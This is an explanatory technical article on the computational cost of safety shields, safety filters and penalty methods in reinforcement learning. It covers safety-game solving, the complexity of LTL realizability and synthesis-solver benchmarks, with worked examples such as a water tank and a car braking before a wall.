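# Computational limits of shield synthesis and real-time safety filters

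## What shields, safety filters and penalties are, and when each must compute

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to control something, such as a delivery drone. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the drone's position and speed), chooses an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. This procedure doesn't prevent harm, because the agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and a policy with a high average reward may still occasionally crash the drone.

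Engineers have three main ways to deal with this. They can subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, so that training steers the agent away from it. They can add a shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. If the agent's output is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, they can add a safety filter that corrects it. These methods compute at different times, and the timing strongly affects how large a system each can serve.

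### Penalties in the training objective

The simplest penalty has a fixed weight, w. The reward for a step becomes r − w·c, where c measures how badly the agent broke the safety rule in that step. If w is small, the agent may get more reward by breaking the rule than by following it. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-specific weights, which can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

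The Lagrangian version replaces the hand-picked weight with one that moves during training. The designer sets a budget d for the total cost, and the training procedure looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

where J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and λ is the weight. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating λ. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, λ tends to rise while the policy exceeds the budget and to fall once the policy is back within it.

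This controls an average. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, a study of heating and ventilation control, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) point out that single steps may exceed the limit even when the average respects it, and that violations occur while the agent is still learning. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, that even after training, penalties do not guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe action.

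### Shields

A shield permits only actions from which the agent can still stay safe. Engineers compute it from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from the study of reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs.

A pre-shield acts before the agent decides and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, as several common ones do. Post-shielding is easier to attach, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that it can slow exploration and that it obscures the link between action and reward unless the designer assigns the reward to the action the shield executed.

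Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in between one and two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100 before the valve could close. The shield must account for such outcomes from every state and under every environment behaviour the model allows, which amounts to solving a game against the environment. For the tank, this game has 602 states, and synthesis took less than a second.

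Requiring absolute safety can rule out too much. A drone can never be certain that another aircraft won't behave wildly, so a shield that tolerates no risk might forbid it to fly at all. Probabilistic shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library in which an action's risk is the probability of later reaching an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as it can from then on. The shield permits every action whose risk is at or below a threshold, or the least risky actions if none meets it. The threshold applies to each step separately, so the total risk can exceed it. An agent that takes a 10% risk four times in a row has run a total risk of about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this downside but accept it, because shields that track past risks tend to be conservative and hard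 to compute.

### Safety filters

Accelerations and motor torques lie on a continuous scale, so there is no finite list of actions to mask. A safety filter takes the input that the agent proposes and replaces it with the nearest one that it can show to be safe. In symbols, it solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to a safety condition on } u$$

and if the proposal already meets the condition, it goes through unchanged. The condition often comes from a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and whose rate of decrease the controller can always limit enough to stay in that set.

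*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more widely, for any combination of a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed input, and a rule for intervening. Some of these filters switch to the fallback at the edge of the safe set, which can make a vehicle jerk back and forth there. Choosing the nearest safe input gives smoother corrections but requires solving an optimisation problem in every cycle. The difficulty of that problem varies considerably. For many vehicle and robot models, the safety condition is linear in the input. If the limits on the input are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), which solvers handle quickly. With a single condition and no limits on the input, a short formula gives the answer directly.

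### When the computation happens

A penalty is computed during training. In the building study, Chen and colleagues trained for 400,000 steps, which took about an hour and a half on 16 processor cores. This produced a small neural network that maps observations directly to actions, with no optimisation problem to solve at run time. The network would have to run anyway, so the penalty adds no computation during operation.

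Most of a shield's computation happens before deployment. Pranger and Könighofer compute the risk of every action in every state once, before training begins, and store the values, so the shield only has to look them up afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues found that a post-shielded agent may keep proposing unsafe actions after training, whether or not the designer penalizes it for them, so the shield must stay active for as long as the agent does.

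A filter computes in every control cycle, but designers usually have to find a barrier function first, which Wang and colleagues call much the harder part. Some methods move work from one stage to the other. Backup barrier functions, for instance, avoid a difficult construction in advance by simulating a fail-safe manoeuvre during each control cycle, which leaves the filter with many constraints instead of one. In tests with a simulated car on a race track, Wang and colleagues merged these into a single smoothed constraint, in line with the other filters they compared. The car avoided a collision in only 73 of 100 runs, although the underlying function had wrongly labelled few unsafe states as safe. They suspect the smoothing caused this, in which case reducing the filter's computation also made it less safe.

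Shield construction can also happen at run time. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), which describes shielding as a counterpart to safety filtering, mentions planners that construct a shield on the fly and use it to prune unsafe branches of their search.

Chen and colleagues also made a rare comparison of these methods on one system, using an agent that had to keep rooms within a comfort band while saving energy and carbon. They trained it with a fixed penalty, with a Lagrangian penalty, and with a safety filter that replaced each action with the nearest one that a model predicted to be acceptable. After about 50,000 steps, the two penalised agents were losing about 150 times as much comfort as the filtered one. After 3 million steps, the Lagrangian agent had the best overall score, with about half the total loss of the filtered agent, whose energy use had got worse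 for reasons the researchers could not establish. The Lagrangian agent still lost about twelve times as much comfort as the filtered one, and the agent with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the comfort requirement. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the early figures are means of three runs and the later ones of only two, all in one simulator. The study's more general point is that this kind of filter needs a model that translates the requirement into a limit on actions; without such a model, a penalty is the only option left.

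### Counting states

The number of states limits how much can be computed in advance. Suppose each variable describing a system can take 100 distinguishable values and the method stores one 8-byte number per state.

| State variables | States | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

A position on a floor takes two variables to describe, and adding velocity makes it four. In the air, position and velocity take six, and a drone whose orientation and rotation also matter takes twelve. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which researchers call the state-space explosion. Better hardware helps little, because with a hundred values per variable, a hundred times the memory makes room for only one more variable. At a billion states per second, one pass over the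 six-variable table takes about 17 minutes, while one pass over the twelve-variable table takes about 32 million years. Systems with only yes-or-no variables eventually have the same problem, since thirty such variables already give more than a billion states.

Könighofer and colleagues put the state of the art for shields at environments with billions of states, or about five variables with 100 values each. The number of states depends on how finely the designer divides each variable and on which variables stay in the model. The race car model of Wang and colleagues has five variables and a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points. That is about 159 million points, compared with 10 billion at 100 values per variable, because the grid uses coarse steps for speed and turning rate. Leaving out a variable saves even more. A shield against collisions doesn't need the air temperature or the drone's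 destination, and each variable dropped makes the table a hundred times smaller. The resulting model is called an abstraction, and finding a good one takes expertise.

### Control periods and worst-case execution time

A filter must finish its calculation within the control period, which is the time between one command and the next. A controller that runs at 100 Hz sends a command every 10 milliseconds, and in that time the system must also read its sensors and run the policy. The length of the period depends on the system being controlled. According to Wilhelm's *Static Timing Analysis of Hard Real-Time Systems*, a side airbag has less than 10 milliseconds to react, and some engine tasks have less than 45 microseconds. The ventilation controller in the building study acts every five minutes, so its period is 30,000 times as long as the 100 Hz controller's.

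A real-time filter has to meet its deadline on every call, so its worst-case execution time, the longest that the calculation can take on the given hardware, matters more than its average speed. Suppose a filter usually takes 3 milliseconds but takes 14 milliseconds once in ten thousand calls. At 100 Hz it has 10 milliseconds per call and runs 360,000 times an hour, so it misses its deadline about 36 times an hour, and any of those misses could come at a dangerous moment. The worst case is hard to determine. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues (2008), in *The worst-case execution-time problem*, attribute much of the difficulty to processor features such as caches, pipelines and branch prediction, which speed up ordinary programs by predicting what comes next. For arbitrary programs, no method can compute the exact value, because it would also solve the halting problem, as TUHH's *WCET Basics*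 explains. Engineers therefore use an upper bound, which may be higher than the true value but never lower. Measurements alone cannot supply this bound. Puaut (2017), in course slides on real-time systems, calls testing necessary but not sufficient, since tests do not cover every scenario.

The running time of a table lookup is easy to bound. An optimisation solver's running time is harder to bound because the number of iterations it needs can vary with the situation. One solution is to fix that number in advance. Chen and colleagues ran their projection for 40 iterations on every input, and let the agent's action through unchanged when the model yielded no acceptable action.

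### Kinds of evidence

Research on these computing requirements comes in several forms that are easy to confuse. A complexity theorem covers every possible algorithm and the hardest problem of each size. It can establish that no program is fast on all safety rules of a certain type, without settling whether an engineer's particular rule is as easy as the water tank.

Benchmarks test particular programs on particular problems. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) reports time and memory for shield synthesis under a limit of 60 seconds. A failure in such a test may mean that the problem is hard, or only that the program was poor or the time limit too short. No run in this benchmark used too much memory within the 60 seconds, so more runs might well have finished with a longer limit. Case studies report on a single system, often after experts have simplified it by hand, so it is unclear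 how much of their success would carry over to other systems.

Most published timings for filters come from desktop or laptop computers. They indicate roughly whether a method is fast enough, but a drone's onboard processor may be several times slower and has other work to do. Timings on embedded hardware remove that doubt but do not establish a worst-case bound. Tests on real vehicles and robots add sensors, delays and motors, so they show whether the whole system keeps up in the situations tested. They also expose errors in the model, which computation alone cannot do. Könighofer and colleagues insist that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model, so a perfectly computed shield will not prevent a collision that its model leaves out.

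Practice in fields where nobody has computed a shield is also evidence, but it is weaker. Computing a shield may take too much computation, there may be no usable model, or nobody may have tried.

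## Complexity theorems on shield synthesis

As with the water tank, computing an exact shield for a finite model means solving a safety game, which the agent plays against its environment. The agent tries never to enter an unsafe state, and the environment, which stands for everything outside the agent's control, tries to force it into one. Few real environments are hostile, but a shield that works against the worst opponent also works against any other behaviour the model allows. Solving a safety game is quick relative to the size of its graph of states and moves, so nearly all the difficulty comes from how large that graph can get.

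### From a rule to a shield

The first step turns the safety rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step and updates its state each time. The water tank from the previous section has a valve that must keep its position for three seconds after each switch. With steps of one second, this rule needs only four states: free to switch, one second since the last switch, two seconds since it, and a violation state that the automaton never leaves. A rule such as "never hit anything" needs only two states.

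The second step combines the automaton with the model of the environment to form a game. Each game state pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton, which tracks progress through the rule. A model with 1,000 states and an automaton with four therefore give at most 4,000 game states.

The third step works backwards from the violations. Let U₀ be the set of states in which the agent has already broken the rule. Each round adds the states from which the environment can force the agent into the set built so far:

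$$U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action there is a response that leads from } s \text{ into } U_k \,\}$$

In a finite game, the set of states marked as lost stops growing after finitely many rounds. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action exactly when every environment response keeps the game in the winning region. Each winning state has at least one such action, because the program would otherwise have marked it as lost. No shield with an exact guarantee can permit more actions, since any other action would let the environment force a violation.

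### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at a speed of v cells per step, with d free cells between the car and the wall. In each step the agent lowers the speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. Whenever the car moves, the environment may push it one cell further, as an icy road might. The car crashes if it moves more cells than are free.

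At speed 1 the car is safe at any distance, even with no free cells, because the agent can brake to 0 before the car moves. At speed 2 the agent can brake only to 1, and with a push the car still covers two cells, so it needs at least two free cells. The table shows the distances that the computation marks as lost in its first four rounds.

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Winning region |
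|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | none | none | none | d ≥ 0 |
| 2 | d ≤ 1 | d ≤ 1 | d ≤ 1 | d ≤ 1 | d ≥ 2 |
| 3 | d ≤ 2 | d ≤ 4 | d ≤ 4 | d ≤ 4 | d ≥ 5 |
| 4 | d ≤ 3 | d ≤ 6 | d ≤ 8 | d ≤ 8 | d ≥ 9 |
| 5 | d ≤ 4 | d ≤ 8 | d ≤ 11 | d ≤ 13 | d ≥ 14 |

At speed 3, a car that brakes to 2 may still travel three cells, so the program marks distances up to 2 as lost in the first round. By the second round, speed 2 is already marked as lost at distances 0 and 1. A car at speed 3 and distance 3 or 4 can end up in one of those states, so the program marks distances 3 and 4 as lost too.

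Full braking from speed v costs at most v cells in the first step, v − 1 in the next, and so on down to 2, while the last step to a standstill costs nothing. Adding these up gives the winning region for every speed of at least 1:

$$d \;\ge\; 2 + 3 + \dots + v \;=\; \frac{(v-1)(v+2)}{2}$$

At speed 3, the resulting shield permits only braking when 5 to 8 cells are free, braking or holding speed when 9 to 13 are free, and all three actions when 14 or more are free.

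### Linear in the graph, exponential in the variables

A program can avoid retesting every state in every round by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions that may still be safe. When it marks a state as lost, it follows the moves into that state backwards and rules out the actions that could lead there. A state whose count falls to zero is also lost. The program follows each move backwards only once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

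With distances from 0 to 99 and speeds from 0 to 9, the car has 1,000 states, of which 156 are lost. Each state has at most three actions with two responses each, which makes at most 6,000 moves. If two such cars must also avoid each other, the program has to treat them as one system with a million states and up to 36 million moves. Four cars have about 1.3 quadrillion moves, and a program that handles a billion moves per second would need 15 days. Five cars would take it almost 250 years. The running time is still linear in the size of the graph, but the state-space explosion has made the graph itself too large. (Designers can sometimes avoid this by splitting the problem into several smaller shields.)

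Probabilistic shields have the same difficulty, although linear programming computes the minimum risk for every state in time polynomial in the number of states.

A few lines of rules can describe the four cars without listing their states, but complexity theory limits how quickly any algorithm can solve safety games described this way. A problem is in EXPTIME if some algorithm solves every input of length n in time at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in n. It is EXPTIME-hard if every problem in EXPTIME can be translated into it in polynomial time, and EXPTIME-complete if it is both in EXPTIME and EXPTIME-hard. Safety games in compact form are EXPTIME-complete. By the time hierarchy theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an EXPTIME-hard problem, so this lower bound does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

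*Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) outlines a hardness proof based on a tiling game. Two players lay tiles in rows of a fixed width, and neighbouring tiles have to match. If the rows are n tiles wide, the tile below the current one was laid n turns earlier, so a short rule can compare the two. Deciding who wins such a game is EXPTIME-hard. Because the proof translates the game into a rule for an agent, deciding whether the agent can keep to that rule is also EXPTIME-hard.

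### The second exponential

So far the rule itself has added little computation, but it can add far more when designers write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about how events may follow one another in time. LTL extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The basic question about an LTL rule is whether it is realizable, meaning that some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does.

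*Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) recounts that Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1963 for a logic more powerful than linear temporal logic (LTL). Michael Rabin and, separately, Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977, and he and Roni Rosner later proved that LTL realizability is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time at most 2^(2^p(n)) for some polynomial p of the input size n. Their method first translates the rule into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have exponentially many states. It then makes this automaton deterministic, which can increase the number of states exponentially again, and finally solves a game on the result.

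The method needs the second step because a nondeterministic automaton may guess what will happen later. Such guesses are harmless when the whole run is already known, but in a game the environment can wait for the guess and then do something else. The automaton that tracks the rule must therefore depend only on what has happened so far, which can require a very large number of states.

A rule about one-time codes shows how many. Suppose a door controller receives a series of n-bit codes, each after a start signal. Then a test signal arrives, followed by one last code, which must differ from all the earlier ones. With b for the current bit and Xⁱ for "i steps from now", the rule is

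$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\mathit{start} \rightarrow \bigvee_{i=1}^{n} \big[(\mathbf{X}^i b \wedge \mathbf{G}(\mathit{test} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}^i \neg b)) \vee (\mathbf{X}^i \neg b \wedge \mathbf{G}(\mathit{test} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}^i b))\big]\Big)$$

where G means "always". In words, for every earlier code there is a position i at which the last code has the opposite bit. The length of the formula grows only with the square of n.

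A nondeterministic automaton can detect violations using on the order of 2ⁿ states, by guessing which code will come back and storing it. A deterministic automaton has to store the entire set of codes received so far. If two different sets led to the same state, the automaton would give the same verdict on a code that belongs to only one of them, and that verdict would be wrong in one case. There are 2ⁿ possible codes and so 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, each of which needs its own state. That makes 256 states for 3-bit codes, about 4.3 billion for 5-bit codes, and about 10⁷⁷ for 8-bit codes.

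An algorithm might avoid building the huge automaton, so the problem's hardness needs a separate proof. That proof uses a similar comparison of codes to simulate a computer with a memory of 2ⁿ cells. The agent writes out the contents of the memory after each computing step, and the two players alternate in choosing what the computer does next. The agent also writes an n-bit address next to each cell, because a rule that linked each cell to its earlier version by counting 2ⁿ steps would be far too long. The environment can point to any cell the agent has just written, and a short rule compares addresses bit by bit to find the earlier version and check the new contents. An agent that writes incorrect contents loses, so the agent wins only if the simulated computation accepts. Deciding whether such computations accept is as hard as any problem in 2EXPTIME.

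Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, call determinization a major performance obstacle that has held back applications of synthesis. Restricting rules to finite runs, as in LTLf, simplifies the automata, but realizability is still 2EXPTIME-complete. The complexity class does not rise when designers also describe the environment with a formula, as *ltlf Synthesis Under Env. for Reach. and Safe. Properties* (2023) shows, or when they supply several rules at once, according to *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026). In both cases the program builds one automaton per formula and takes their product, and building the individual automata takes most of the computation.

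### The dispute over Safety LTL

A shield enforces only safety rules, whose violations show up after finitely many steps. It does not enforce demands such as "the drone eventually arrives", so the bound for full LTL may overstate the complexity of shield synthesis. Safety LTL consists of the LTL formulas that contain no "eventually" or "until" after every "not" is moved directly in front of a basic statement. It can express every safety rule that LTL can.

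*On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2021) claimed to prove that Safety LTL realizability is EXPTIME-complete, against an earlier conjecture that it is 2EXPTIME-complete. Arteche and Hermo later acknowledged a flaw in the proof, and Artale and colleagues then published a proof that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Their proof starts from LTLf and adds a variable with which the agent marks the end of the finite run. This turns an LTLf rule into a rule that something good must happen within finite time. The proof then swaps the players, which gives a Safety LTL rule because one side reaches its goal exactly when the other fails to prevent it.

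Arteche and Hermo (2024), in *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL*, judge both completeness proofs incorrect, including their own. They place Safety LTL realizability in 2EXPTIME and give EXPTIME-hardness as the best known lower bound. Artale and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025 and still state in the abstract that some of the fragments they cover are 2EXPTIME-complete, without naming them. The exact class therefore remains in dispute, and designers can safely rely only on the two bounds.

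The one-time-code rule is a safety rule whose deterministic automaton has doubly exponential size. This makes the higher complexity class plausible but doesn't prove it, because a better algorithm might solve the game without building that automaton. The hardness proof for full LTL doesn't transfer as it stands, because it requires the agent to reach acceptance eventually, which Safety LTL cannot express. Whichever side is right, the known algorithms for Safety LTL take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

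### Cheaper ways to write rules

Designers can often avoid the second exponential by writing the rule differently. The table compares the options.

| Form of the rule | Cost of deciding realizability |
|---|---|
| One "always", with "next" as the only time operator inside | EXPTIME-complete |
| One "always", with only past-time operators inside | EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables |
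| PPLTL+ | EXPTIME-complete |
| Safety LTL | in 2EXPTIME and EXPTIME-hard |
| LTLf and LTLf+ | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The valve rule, "always, if the valve switches now, it doesn't switch at the next step or the one after", fits the first row. An automaton for such a rule needs to store only as many of the most recent steps as there are "next" operators in the deepest chain. The one-time-code rule doesn't fit, because it has a second "always" inside the first.

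The second row states the same rule in terms of the past: always, if the valve switches now, it did not switch at either of the last two steps. Past-time rules need smaller automata because the past is already fixed, so the automaton never has to track several possible continuations. It stores one bit for each part of the formula, so a formula with k parts needs at most about 2^k states. The automaton updates these bits at every step. For "there has been an alarm", the new bit is true if an alarm sounds now or the old bit was true. Artale and colleagues point out that past-time rules under a single "always" can also express every safety rule that LTL can.

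Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1), splits a specification into a part that lists the allowed moves and a part of the form "if certain things happen again and again, then certain other things also happen again and again". A robot on a grid that may move only to adjacent cells and must keep returning to a charger fits this form well. Ehlers and Khalimov (2024), in *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis (full version)*, report that GR(1) lowers the complexity of synthesis from doubly to singly exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables, and to polynomial if that number is fixed. But GR(1) synthesis no longer applies if even one requirement falls outside the form, such as the robot eventually staying in a stable zone for good. Their method allows such exceptions and is meant to slow down only gradually as they accumulate. A pure safety shield needs only the first part of a GR(1) specification,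 so its computation reduces to the safety game described above.

PPLTL+ extends the past-time approach to all of LTL. Aminof and colleagues let the designer require that a past-time formula holds after every step, after at least one step, after infinitely many steps, or after all but finitely many. Combinations of these requirements can express everything LTL can, yet synthesis is only EXPTIME-complete. Synthesis for LTLf+, which applies the same construction to LTLf, remains 2EXPTIME-complete. For a specification of length n, *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) gives game sizes of at most 2ⁿ for PPLTL+ and 2^(2ⁿ) for LTLf+.

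This doesn't contradict Pnueli and Rosner's theorem, because complexity classes bound time as a function of input length, and translating a rule into past-time form can make it much longer. The deterministic automaton for the one-time-code rule has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, while a past-time formula of length m gives an automaton with at most 2^m states, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Any past-time version of the rule must therefore have length at least on the order of 2ⁿ, so the second exponential appears in the length of the formula rather than in the computation.

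Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024) prove in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* that some past-time rules are exponentially shorter than any equivalent in LTLf, and that some LTLf rules are exponentially shorter than any past-time equivalent. Designers can't rely on automatic translation to produce a short rule, because the best known upper bound on the length of the result is triply exponential. They still get the saving if they can state their rule briefly in terms of the past, which is easy for rules like the valve's.

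### Partial observation, several agents and infinite models

The bounds so far assume that the shield observes the exact state. If sensors hide part of it, the shield has to work with the set of all states that fit its observations. A model with N states has up to 2^N such sets, and solving the game is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the graph, compared with linear time under full observation. If the model is described by n Boolean variables, there are 2ⁿ states and up to 2^(2ⁿ) sets. Synthesis for full LTL stays in 2EXPTIME even with hidden information, because one determinization can handle both the rule and the missing observations.

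Some systems can be much easier. Suppose the car's distance sensor may be off by three cells while its speed reading is exact. A shorter distance is never better for the car, so the shield only has to track the smallest distance that fits the readings and look it up in its existing table. The shield is still exact even though it tracks one number instead of the whole set of possible states.

The problem can become undecidable when several agents cannot share what they observe, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. Pnueli and Rosner proved this in 1990 for two agents with separate inputs. Their proof again has the agents write out a computation. The environment privately asks each agent for the contents of the memory at some point in time, and the rule compares the two answers. Since neither agent knows what the other has to answer, their answers can always be consistent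 only if both follow the computation faithfully. An algorithm that decided whether the agents can succeed would therefore solve the halting problem. Even when the rule is a single "always" with only "next" inside, the problem is decidable for some arrangements of agents and undecidable for others.

A central shield avoids undecidability if it receives every agent's observations and can overrule every agent. Synthesizing it then means solving an ordinary game, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Limiting the size of the controllers in advance also avoids undecidability, because it leaves finitely many candidates to check. However, a negative answer rules out only controllers within the limit.

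In models with infinitely many states, the backward computation may never stop. The car is an example if it has no top speed. The computation settles speed 2 in the first round, speed 3 in the second, and speed v in round v − 1, so every round changes something. The formula for the winning region still covers all speeds, and a person can prove it by induction, but a program that only adds one layer after another would never reach it.

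Whether an algorithm exists for such models depends on what the rules can compare. If they compare only numbers at the same moment, such as "the speed is below the limit", a program can replace each comparison with a yes-or-no variable, add a condition on which combinations can occur, and solve the resulting finite problem. This works as long as an algorithm can determine the possible combinations. If the rules can also refer to a variable's previous value, realizability is undecidable in general, because they can require a number to rise or fall by exactly one, and two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program.

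*First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a procedure for rules of this second kind. Any strategy it returns is correct, but it is guaranteed to find one only if the rule is realizable within some bound. It always gives an answer for several restricted classes of rules. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) studies how to explain to a designer why no shield exists for a specification.

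### Worst cases and exact answers

These lower bounds describe the worst case, so they leave open how hard a particular designer's rule is. The collision rule for the car has a two-state automaton, so it avoids the double exponential of LTL, and the difficulty depends only on the number of states in the model. Experts have also misjudged how often the bad cases arise. Khalimov reports that a program using the standard determinization procedure did very well in a 2017 synthesis competition, despite a common belief that the procedure was impractical.

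The theorems also cover only exact answers. A shield can be safe without permitting every safe action, and such a conservative shield may be much easier to compute. For the car, a designer might guess the region d ≥ v² and confirm that it works by checking one step. Braking from speed v uses at most v cells, which leaves at least v² − v, and this is never less than the (v − 1)² cells that the region requires at the new speed. The check takes one line of algebra, holds for every speed, and needs no backward computation. However, the shield causes some unnecessary braking, since it requires 9 free cells at speed 3, where 5 would be enough, and 25 at speed 5, where 14 would be enough.

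Checking a proposed region is easier than finding one, and a bad guess may leave out the agent's starting state. A method that always found a suitable region containing the starting state, or correctly reported that none exists, would solve the original game, so the same lower bounds would apply to it. Fast conservative methods must therefore sometimes fail to find a shield when one exists.

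## Solver benchmarks for safety games

The size of the safety game a program can solve depends on how the program stores the game and how much of the game it has to build. A program that lists every state and move, as in the car example, fills a large server's memory at around a billion states. Synthesis tools therefore try to avoid listing everything, and an annual competition has measured their success since 2014.

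### Storing sets of states as diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores a set of states as a series of tests on the bits that describe a state. Each node tests one bit and has one edge for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The program saves space by merging nodes from which all remaining tests are the same.

Suppose two robots move on a floor with eight cells, each numbered with three bits. The unsafe set consists of the eight joint states, out of 64, in which both robots occupy the same cell. A diagram can test both robots' first bits, then their second bits, then their third. If two bits differ, the path ends in "not in the set". If they match, the path leads to the same next node whether both are 0 or both are 1. Each bit position takes three nodes, so the diagram has nine. On a floor with 2²⁰ cells, about a million, there are about 1.1 trillion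 joint states, but the diagram has only 60 nodes.

The saving depends on the order of the tests. If the diagram tests all the bits of the first robot before any bit of the second, it needs a separate branch for each cell the first robot could be in. With n bits per robot, it has 3·2ⁿ − 3 nodes, which is 21 for the small floor and more than three million for the large one. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so tools use rules of thumb. For some sets, every order gives a large diagram. Randal Bryant, who gave these diagrams their modern form in 1986, proved that the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs an exponentially large diagram under every order. Models of motion that multiply variables, such as speed and turning rate, may have the same problem.

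A solver that uses binary decision diagrams stores the lost states in one diagram and the possible moves in another, so each round of the backward computation handles whole sets of states at once. The solver has to eliminate the bits for actions and responses one at a time, and in the worst case each elimination roughly squares the size of the diagram. Intermediate diagrams can therefore exhaust the memory even when the final one is small. Using diagrams also doesn't reduce the number of rounds. If a violation occurs when a 30-bit timer runs out, each round marks only one more timer value as lost, so the computation needs about a billion rounds even though every diagram along the way has at most 30 nodes.

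Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, report a 2020 comparison using Knor, a solver for parity games, which have a more general winning condition than safety games. Switching Knor from an explicit representation to BDDs cut its solving time on 122 games from 12.7 to 1.6 seconds. These games were easy because the organisers had translated them from LTL rules, and the translation succeeded only when the resulting game was small. Jacobs and colleagues judge explicit algorithms better on artificially constructed hard games.

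### Searching with a SAT solver

A SAT solver looks for values of yes-or-no variables that make a given formula true. In bounded synthesis, a synthesis tool fixes how many memory states the controller may have and writes a formula whose solutions are exactly the correct controllers of that size. If the formula has no solution, the tool raises the limit and tries again. This works well when a small controller exists, however large the game is, but badly when the smallest controller is large. This search never terminates if no controller exists, so tools run a second search for a winning strategy for the environment.

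A SAT solver can also compute the winning region of a safety game by exclusion. It finds a state from which the environment can force the agent out of the current candidate region. The program then drops the bits of that state that don't matter and excludes every state that matches the remaining bits. This fails when a region needs too many exclusions. If the safe states are those in which an even number of 20 bits are set, no bit can be dropped, and the program has to exclude 524,288 states one by one. A BDD for the same set has 39 nodes. Other regions need few exclusions but a large BDD, so neither representation is better in general.

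In the 2021 competition, the tools based on bounded synthesis together solved 761 of 942 problems, and the tools that build a deterministic automaton solved 842. Bounded synthesis solved only 27 problems that no automaton-based tool solved. Jacobs and colleagues also cite an experiment with Acacia bonsai, a tool that limits how often a run may visit certain bad states. Of the 667 problems it solved, 546 needed a limit of only 2, and none needed more than 8. But each run had about a minute, so the count would tend to miss problems that need a high limit.

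### Building only part of the game

A program can also stop before building the whole game. Strix and SemML, two tools for LTL rules, add states a few at a time and regularly check whether either player already wins. To check whether the agent wins, they treat every unbuilt state as a loss for the agent. If the agent still wins, it also wins the full game, since no unbuilt state can be worse than a loss. The same check for the environment can prove that no safe strategy exists.

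The program has to follow every move of the environment but needs only one good move for the agent, so the saving depends on picking good moves early. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to pick them. Each state in the game carries formulas that describe what the agent still has to achieve, and a set of decision trees ranks the possible moves by features of these formulas. The trees were trained on 1,000 randomly assembled rules with automata of at most 500 states. A bad ranking slows the program but can't cause a wrong answer, because the program computes an exact solution for the part of the game it has built.

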